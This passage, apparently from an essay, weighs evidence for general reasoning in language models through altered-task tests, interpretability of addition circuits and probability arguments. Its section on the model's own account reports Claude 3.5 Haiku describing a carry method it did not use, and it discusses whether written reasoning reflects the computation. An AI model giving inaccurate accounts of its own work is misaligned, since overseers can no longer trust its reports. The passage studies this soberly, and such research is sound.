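In an earlier study by Webb's group, people solved 51.5% of the problems with two-letter steps. Four of the five models scored higher, and GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to have done so by continuing the ordinary alphabet. But Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, and their test came from Webb's group, which had already published it, so the training data may have included similar puzzles.

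The weaker models still had surprising gaps. With two-letter steps, Qwen3.8-27B corrected only 3% of the sequences that contained a wrong letter, though it averaged about 75% on the other five kinds of problem. A person who could extend and sort strings in the new alphabet would probably correct more than 3% of these sequences, so Qwen may not have had a single method for handling order. The models also differed widely, so a signature in one language model is poor evidence about another.

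An even smaller alteration changes only the numbers in a problem. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked, "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Someone who sees this can answer the question for any small numbers. Over 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

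Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same families, such as how many girls there were in total, which also has the answer M + 1. The models answered these reliably whatever the numbers, so they could read the question, follow the family relationships and add one. Format is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result. Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their accuracy also varied widely on some versions of the problem.

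### Right answers from unintended rules

A system can also get an altered or unfamiliar task right for reasons the test's designer did not intend. The best-known example involves the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. ARC tasks are coloured-grid puzzles like those in Mitchell's talk, with a few solved examples and a new grid to complete. Chollet built them from ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, to allow a fair comparison between people and machines. In a 2024 contest, the best program solved about 54% of the hidden tasks. Soon after, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a similar set.

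*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), from Mitchell's group, examined whether models were succeeding through the ideas Chollet had in mind. The researchers used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the finished grid and for the rule in words. Given the grids as digits and a medium allowance for reasoning, o3 got 77% right, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People, who saw colours, got 73%.

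The researchers then read the rules. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's rule matched it. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another task, the solver had to pick out the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the least common digits and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

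Rules like these partly explain why Mitchell found that models stated the intended rule less often than people did when the grid was right (about 70% against 90%). Some of the models' other rules did not fit the examples at all. People do not solve these puzzles by sorting colours by their digits, though someone who saw only the digits might well try it. It is also a poor general method, because it depends on which digit happens to stand for which colour. One could test whether a model depends on the digits by renumbering the colours and giving it the same task again. A model that looks for the middle colour would do as well as before, but one that sorts by digit would often go wrong.

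Renumbering would also help with a weakness of the study, which is that a model may not use the rule it states. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. That is somewhat reassuring, but two rules can produce the same grid, as the task with the middle colour shows. Claude might have found the middle colour in some way that it couldn't report, then composed a rule to fit. How a model handles renumbered colours is better evidence of the rule it uses than its own account.

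When the researchers showed the models images instead of digits, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. o3 improved from 6% to 29% when it could run Python code, which it often used to analyse the image. Yet a substantial share of the rules the models wrote for the images captured the intended idea. The models often misjudged the size of the grid and couldn't produce the answer even when they had found the rule. Accuracy alone could therefore overstate the models' ability with digits and understate it with images. Without the written rules, the researchers could easily have mistaken a problem with the format for a failure to grasp the concept.

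### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* tested whether models can tell when a familiar type of question does not need its usual type of answer. The researchers collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, three days after Friday, so no trick is needed. Each of nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each on paper.

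| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models got 68% right overall and people got 66%, so total scores alone would have shown almost no difference. But 91% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there, while people's most common mistake was to take a real riddle too literally. This is a clear example of a signature, and it suggests that the models and the people were answering in different ways.

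The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 99% on the real riddles to 30% on the altered ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 98% to 91%. The test also favoured quick answers from the models. The researchers did not use extended reasoning modes and asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people could take as long as they liked. GPT-5.4, which did well on scrambled alphabets at high reasoning effort, got only 44% of the altered riddles right. The two tasks are too different to show what extra reasoning would do, but the riddle results are probably a better measure of the models' first reactions than of the best they can do.

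In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three. In 2023, Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, though the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions took the glass into account. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (*Synthese*, 2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that this was because people had discussed Fraser's version online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

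Collins and Thorne therefore wrote a new version in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In April 2025, they gave it to 20 models, and all 20 recommended switching. None considered that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car. They also asked 14 people, but excluded two who gave no explanation and two who got stuck disputing the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car.

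The difference is striking, but the comparison was uneven. Collins and Thorne explained the ordinary problem and its solution to the people before asking the new question, which made the apocalypse stand out as the change. The models saw only the new question. One of the ten people also pointed out that switching is the right advice for anyone who still wants the car.

Collins and Thorne's explanation for why models improve is hard to test. They expect models to handle the apocalypse version within a year or two, because their paper will have added it to the written record. A model's success therefore wouldn't count against their view, even though they could cite a failure in support of it. A version that nobody had published would be a fairer test, and Collins seems to have tried one. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where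 they were. ChatGPT handled this "perfectly", and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so is a puzzle. One success is not strong evidence, but it is difficult to explain if models depend on someone having written the answer down.

### Errors that people share

Researchers usually alter tasks to show that a model is swayed by details that should not matter, and they assume that people are not. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption on 142 people and 46 models, using short everyday scenes with a choice of two endings. In one scene, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. It should get colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people frequently got this wrong. When the scene had coffee instead of soup, 79% of people answered correctly, compared with fewer than 1% when it had stew.

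People were right 71% of the time across all the scenes, and models tended to make mistakes where people did. Gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled people most, found the same types of scene difficult, and its results had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. When Studdiford and Lupyan questioned another 70 people and later repeated the questions they had missed, people tended to make the same mistakes again and sometimes defended them, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Experiments on the models' internals also linked their resemblance to people with components that respond to the particular objects in a scene. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. Errors like these would therefore be evidence that a model does not reason only if they were also evidence that people do not.

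An error that people also make is no evidence that a model works by a non-human route. It may even be evidence of a similar route, but only weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing could learn people's usual answers without learning how people reach them. The error is still a failure, since a person or model that predicts the stew will get warmer is wrong. But it doesn't show that either lacks a general method, because people can usually see this kind of mistake if they stop to think, and a model may be able to as well.

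Some results still distinguish people from models despite this argument. People and models made opposite mistakes on the riddles, and people could handle invented alphabets that GPT-4 could not. Irrelevant details influence both people and models, so that influence alone doesn't separate them, but which details influence them, and in which direction, can still be informative.

It is also not always clear that a detail is irrelevant. People who said that the stew would get warmer may have assumed that the question mentioned the stove for a reason, and people in the Monty Hall study may have assumed the same about the apocalypse. Studdiford and Lupyan counted the assumption about the stove as an error, while Collins and Thorne treated the one about the apocalypse as a sign of understanding. Researchers should therefore find out how people read an altered question before using it to judge a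 model. *Response* (2023), an early test of GPT-3 with an invented alphabet, used its human results in this way, to confirm that the puzzles were valid rather than to set a standard for GPT-3.

The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study were more accurate than people but resembled them less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%. They may have resembled people less partly because they made few errors, which left few that could match human ones. It would make little sense to mark these models down for not making human mistakes, unless the aim was to model human thinking.

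### When the errors disappear

Errors can rule out a method more easily than correct answers can establish one. Someone who only applied the cipher rule would not turn a message into a famous quotation, so such errors count strongly against the explanation that the system was only applying the rule. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on scrambled alphabets count against its having continued the ordinary alphabet, but they fit many other methods. It could have moved along the new alphabet one letter at a time, as a person might, or numbered the letters and done arithmetic. Long and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone does not identify the reasoning behind an answer.

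One response is to make the task harder until errors return. o1-preview seemed equally good at sorting words into alphabetical order and into reverse alphabetical order, which is much less common in training text. McCoy and colleagues then gave it lists in which every word began with the letter i, so that it had to compare later letters. On these lists it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order, a difference that had not shown up on the easier lists.

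An altered task also doesn't stay unfamiliar. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on examples of the Alice problem, and it went from failing completely to performing strongly on versions with different numbers. A developer whose training data included the published problem could produce the same improvement by accident. Anyone repeating one of these tests on a new model should therefore write new alterations and try them on people first.

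## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have a copy of a model can examine its computation directly, without waiting for it to make mistakes. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer alters that list. Researchers can read all these numbers exactly and overwrite any of them while the model runs, which nobody can do with a person's brain. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and some of its clearest results concern addition.

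### A network that adds by turning

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that learned to add the way one adds hours on a clock, by a route nobody had planned. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The network's clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so the right answer to 68 + 57 was 12 (125 minus 113). The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

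A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network places each number on a circle and combines the two positions by rotation. It represents a position by the cosine and sine of its angle, and it gets the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two identities that students meet in school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

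The sum 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock is small enough to do by hand. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The cosine and sine of 210° are −0.866 and −0.5, and those of 240° are −0.5 and −0.866. Putting these into the identities gives:

cosine of the sum = (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sine of the sum = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

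The network scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the result, so the right answer scores 1 and all others score less. On a single circle with 113 positions, neighbouring candidates would have almost the same score. For 68 + 57, the correct answer 12 would score 1 and the wrong answer 13 would score 0.998. The network separates them by using five circles, on which adding one moves a number 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places instead of one. If all five circles count equally, 12 gets a total of 5 and 13 gets about −2. Each circle's scores form a wave across the candidates, and the five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

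Nanda and colleagues then checked that the network depended on these waves. Deleting the five frequencies from its output reduced its performance to chance, while deleting everything else slightly improved it. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 middle-layer neurons with values calculated from simple wave formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change.

This is about as direct as evidence of a non-human route gets. People almost never add by multiplying sines and cosines. The method is also general within the network's narrow domain, since it works for pairs that were not in the training data. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro reasonably counts circuits like this one as evidence against dismissing a network's successes as mimicry.

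The network did begin by storing answers. Early in training it got the training pairs right and most others wrong, and its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. But the wave method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. For thousands of passes, someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the network was just memorising. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply when training removed the stored answers, which had been masking a method that was already largely in place.

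Other networks trained on the same task have learned different circuits, depending on the training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that these circuits all implement a single abstract algorithm. Whether the networks share a route therefore depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. The same is true of two children who both carry when they add but recall single-digit sums differently.

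Researchers can also miss a tidy, general method by looking for it in the wrong way, so a failed search is weak evidence that a network has none. When networks learned to multiply on such a clock, they seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a much messier process. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. A suitable tool shows that the network converts multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with seven positions, for example, 2 is the same as 3² (9) and 6 is the same as 3³ (27). To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which is at position 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also at position 5.

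### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A network that only does clock sums is much easier to study than a language model, which learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, handles short prompts, including sums of two-digit numbers.

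A single neuron in such a model is often involved in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for part of the model, made of 30 million "features". A feature usually activates for something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that researchers can use the stand-in to graph the steps that led to a particular output.

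For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path fixed the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The two paths together give 95 because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, since the estimate is already based on both numbers in full.

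This route is less foreign than the waves. Most people have also memorised single-digit sums, and a shopper might well think "a bit over ninety, and it ends in 5". But it differs from the column method, and few people would normally add by working out a rough estimate and an exact last digit at the same time.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how the model had produced 95 in that same conversation, they found the same features as before. The reply described the method taught in school rather than the one they had traced, apart from the correct detail that the sum of 6 and 9 ends in 5.

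They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model explaining an answer after giving it runs a new computation, which may not draw on whatever produced the answer. The explanation may just be a plausible story. More transcripts can't show whether it is accurate, because a made-up explanation and a true one can look identical.

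When a model explains a sum by saying "I carried the 1", it is making a claim about its algorithm (Marr's middle level), and that claim can be false whatever the hardware. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that it is unfair to expect a model to report its neural activity, since people don't report theirs. That is a good reply to anyone who expects a list of active neurons, but it doesn't address claims about the algorithm. It is sensible to treat such accounts with caution, whether they come from people or from models.

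Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is a somewhat different case, because the model can read it back and use it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether models do this by deleting one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checking whether the answer changed. The answer changed between 74% and 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, but less than 2% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 on 486 medical questions.

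A model's written reasoning may have helped it even if deleting a sentence leaves the answer unchanged, since other sentences may contain the same information or the model may fill the gap. Written reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on school mathematics by 94 percentage points, so it was clearly part of how the model reached its answers, yet deleting any one sentence changed only about 1% of them.

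Developers may be able to train models to describe their own workings more accurately, which is the aim of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). But someone would have to check those descriptions against the model's internals before relying on them.

### From a pattern to a mechanism

The graph for 36 + 59 comes from the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues test it on the original model. Their work on the last-digit path shows the steps for turning an observation like this into evidence.

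1. Find a candidate mechanism. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.
2. Predict what altering it will do. If the feature supplies the last digit of the sum, then replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 should change a final 5 into an 8, since 9 + 9 = 18.
3. Alter it. The researchers made this replacement while the model was completing a date, and the date changed from 1995 to 1998.
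4. Check cases outside the original sample. The date was already such a case, because it came from a citation of the journal *Polymer* and contained no plus sign.

The model had calculated the year in the citation by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The same feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicted that an observation starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Someone who saw only these documents might have assumed that the model was continuing a familiar list.

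The second step is easy to skip, but a changed answer is weak evidence unless it was predicted, because damage to any of many parts of a model would make it get a sum wrong. The replacement produced the specific wrong answer that the hypothesis predicted. Pfungst's experiments were strong evidence for the same reason, since he could get Hans to give any number he chose by deliberately moving his head.

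Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used similar tests to look for the wave method in three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a kind of helix, which combines a line that tracks size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 distinguishes odd from even.

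To test whether a model uses a helix to represent numbers, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with one calculated from the helix formula for the right number. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this shifted the output towards the right sum about 86% as much as inserting the model's own representation of the right number did. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula wasn't simply flexible enough to fit anything.

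Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotating these helices, but they could not isolate the step that combines two of them. They also accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use together. The evidence that these language models use waves is therefore good, but less complete than the evidence for Nanda's network.

### Rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and came to a different conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules of thumb.

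The researchers' main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron identifies 158, but their small effects combine to favor it. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules like these.

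They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and generally fell less on other sums. When the models got a sum wrong, enough relevant rules applied, but they increased support for the right answer too little.

A collection of rules is less certain to work on new cases than a general non-human method. Anyone who understands the wave method can predict that it will work for every pair of numbers on the clock, because the same identities apply to all of them. A collection of rules works on a new case only if enough accurate rules happen to cover it, so a system that relies on one can score well on a test and still have gaps that nobody has found. Such a system does more than recall stored answers, but it may not have the capability.

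A method can still be general if it consists of partial rules. In Claude's case, "near 92" and "ends in 5" are each too vague to answer the question. But if the estimate is always within 5 of the true sum, and the model gets the last digit right for every pair of digits, the two rules together solve every sum of two-digit numbers. If the estimate is sometimes off by more than that, the same rules will give answers that are wrong by exactly 10. Such errors would be a good sign of this method, and someone could look for them without examining the inside of the model.

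The two studies may also be describing some of the same neurons. If a neuron is active whenever a sum ends in 5, one group would see a rule of thumb and the other a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of the mechanism. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger numbers, but I don't think this evidence shows whether these models have a fully general method for addition.

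For some tasks, a collection of rules may be enough. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a model that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Later work, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that the model predicts moves using many rules of thumb. An Othello board has only 64 squares, so a large enough set of rules could plausibly cover it. Numbers have no such size limit, so Nikankin and colleagues find the same approach more worrying in arithmetic.

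The more recent *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the same mechanism it uses to add ordinary decimal numbers. It uses this mechanism rather than a circle with twelve positions, which would suit months, or one with seven, which would suit weekdays. In effect, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and must then convert 14 to February.

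*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a mechanism is a reason to trust the model on additions it has never seen, as long as the model keeps using it. It also notes that the mechanism consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own. This fits the idea that partial rules can form a general method. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links the reuse of internal circuits to success on sums in other formats, so evidence of this kind may help predict where a model will fail.

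### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

People may be able to use a route that they don't currently use. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations.

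In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. They extracted candidates from its internal activations and kept those that seemed new and teachable. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried a new set.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
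|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, which suggests that they learned something they could apply to new positions. But the study was small, and the percentages look like scores out of about 12 or 16. If so, the fourth player gained only one position, and practice alone could explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters might also have learned a different rule that happened to favour the same moves, and it is no easier to infer a method from a person's correct answers than from an AI system's.

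Because Schut and colleagues selected concepts for being teachable, their result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn. Some of what chess programs do may be much harder to put in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may represent the familiar ones in a form the researchers' tools missed, as happened with clock multiplication.

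If grandmasters adopt AlphaZero's ideas, its route will become more human even though the program hasn't changed. This is because "non-human" is relative to how people work at a given time, not to what they could learn.

### How much these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean the graphs explain a quarter of the model's behaviour, because the prompts were mostly short, the published cases are the successes, and even in those cases the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

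The figure also comes from a model that was two years old by late 2026. The 2026 work on months and weekdays studied a model with eight billion parameters, and the largest model in Nikankin's study had 70 billion. None of these studies traced how the strongest current systems add. Those systems might use the same methods, but Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, and that the way a model splits numbers into tokens can also force it to add differently.

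Longer answers are also harder to explain, because each of Anthropic's graphs covers the choice of one token, and a model working on a hard problem may write many thousands. If some of those tokens form a program that does the arithmetic, a processor computes the sum in its binary circuits, by a method that engineers fully understand. Researchers would then need to explain how the model came to write the right program.

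## When a success is surprising enough to count

Researchers can't yet trace how the strongest systems produce a long answer, and most outsiders can't look inside those systems at all, so both groups have to judge by results. Many methods could produce the same correct answer, but some are more likely to produce it than others.

A success is evidence of a capability to the extent that it would be unlikely if the model were only predicting patterns and likely if it were using a general method. Both conditions are necessary. If a model named next week's winning lottery numbers, neither pattern prediction nor any general method would explain it well, and the sensible conclusion would be luck or a leak.

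### What one success is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, uses it as follows:

Pr(G | S) / Pr(P | S) = [Pr(G) / Pr(P)] × [Pr(S | G) / Pr(S | P)]

Here G means that the model has a general method, P means that it relies on pattern prediction, S is the success, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, the odds of a general method after the success equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

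Suppose a model solves a well-known mathematical problem. A model with a general method would solve it with probability 0.8 (all the numbers here are made up). A model that relies on pattern prediction would solve it with probability 0.4, because the solution is probably in its training data. The success therefore only doubles the odds that the model has a general method (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). Now suppose the examiner writes a new problem of the same difficulty and can rule out that it or its solution was in the training data. The probability of success is still 0.8 with a general method but falls to 0.01 with pattern prediction, so a success multiplies the odds by 80.

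How far this moves an observer depends on where the observer starts.

| Belief in a general method before the test | After a success, contamination likely | After a success, contamination excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 1% | 2% | 45% |

Two people can therefore agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the model. Failure is also weaker evidence than success here. A model with a general method fails the new problem with probability 0.2, and a model without one fails with probability 0.99. A failure therefore divides the odds that the model has a general method by about five, while a success multiplies them by 80.

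The weakest estimate is the 0.01 probability that pattern prediction would succeed. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the problem leaked, and that pattern prediction would then succeed with probability 0.4. Its probability of success becomes 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0295, and the ratio falls from 80 to 27. Selective reporting lowers the ratio even more. If someone tries a hundred such problems and publishes only a success, a model that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model with a general method would almost certainly do so too, so the ratio is only about 1.6.

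Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that the same output can be evidence of reasoning or of copying, depending on whether the training data contain something close to it. He wants anyone who credits an AI system with a discovery to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full record of the conversation. Without these, in his view, nobody can refute the claim that the model reasoned.

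That seems right for a new lemma in a crowded field, where a search could easily miss a proof in another language or notation, but it is too strong as a general rule. Nobody needs to search the training data to know that they do not contain most sums of random twenty-digit numbers, and researchers can also train a model only on text from before an answer existed. If pattern prediction could never produce the success, as some impossibility claims hold, the ratio would have no upper limit.

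Even a very large ratio may give no evidence about the route. Suppose an observer gives pattern prediction a probability of 50%, a general method like the human one 25%, and a general method unlike it 25%. The model then solves the new problem, which either general method would do with probability 0.8. Pattern prediction drops to about 1%, and the two general methods rise to just over 49% each. The observer is now nearly certain that the model has a general method but has learned nothing about whether that method is like the human one, because the success was equally likely under both.

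### Lovelace's objection

The idea that a machine might show its ability by surprising people is much older than language models. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) considered several versions of this objection and preferred the one that says a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer it directly by saying that machines often surprised him.

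Turing said machines often surprised him because he had not worked out what they would do, or had done so carelessly, for example by assuming that two voltages were the same. He expected critics to reply that such surprises came from his own mind and were no credit to the machine. He answered that people wrongly imagine that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A machine that works out consequences people have missed may therefore be doing something worthwhile.

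This is a good answer to someone who thinks a machine cannot tell its makers anything new. But Turing's surprise depended on how well he had done his own calculation. If he had checked the voltages, the machine would have given the same output without surprising him.

Another of Turing's examples shows that unpredictability is not enough either. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. He used it to show that a machine can follow laws that an observer can't discover. Its replies would have been unexpected without being successes at any task.

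Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted something stricter than astonishment. They thought that Turing's own test encouraged programmers to build systems that merely trick people. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out the conditions of their alternative. A system passes if:

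- it produces some output;
- it produced that output by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault;
- its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks supports the third condition as a sceptic. He writes that programs sometimes surprise him too, but that their answers always result from their programming, and that the important question is whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards.

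Whether a system passes depends on what "explain" means. Riedl reports the complaint that no system can pass, because anyone able to build it could also explain its output with enough time. If only explanations people have already found count, the test is too easy. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the model would seem to pass on most of the others, even when its answer was wrong. The small network that adds by rotation would have passed until researchers worked out its method and failed afterwards, although its ability to add had not changed. The test therefore measures what people know about a system.

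Philosophers raise a similar complaint about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as developers make models larger. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) points out that researchers often define these abilities as ones that nobody could have predicted. Almost no result could then contradict the claim that larger models will gain unpredictable abilities, because the claim doesn't name the ability or the size at which it should appear.

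An ability may also seem to appear suddenly because of how it is scored, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in work that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to score a point, and its errors on different digits are independent. As its accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score on whole sums rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Someone who saw only the scores on whole sums might be surprised by the jump, even though the model had improved steadily on single digits.

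Riedl's own version of the Lovelace test comes closer to a useful measure. A human judge asks for a story, painting or other artefact that meets as many conditions as the judge likes. In his example, the judge wants a love story with an alien abduction, a heroine who saves the world and a cat that can talk. A referee checks that an average person could do the task. Each added condition makes it less likely that a suitable story already exists for the system to copy, whether or not the result surprises anyone. Riedl did not calculate this probability, but researchers later did so for a similar test.

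### Counting what the training text could contain

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language and reasoning skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. They picked a few skills and one topic at random and asked a model for a text on that topic that used every skill. A text with k skills could have at most k − 1 sentences.

One task was to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. In GPT-4's text, a duellist boasts that victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground, claims to be nimble, as most famous duellists are, and says that only uneven ground could bring defeat. The first attempt was one sentence over the limit, and GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check. When the researchers tried some four-skill tasks themselves, each took them more than seven minutes.

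Their argument turns on how many of these combinations could have appeared in training. They removed the 17 commonest skills, which left 84. The number of ways to choose five of these is

(84 × 83 × 82 × 81 × 80) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 31 million,

or about 3.1 billion combinations once each set has 100 possible topics. With six skills there are about 41 billion.

These numbers alone don't settle the matter, because a training corpus may contain tens of billions of sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how rare the ingredients are. In RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 0.0144, the average frequency of a topic at no more than 0.0022, and the number of sentences at no more than 50 billion. If skills occur independently of each other, the expected number of appearances of a given combination of five skills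 and a topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

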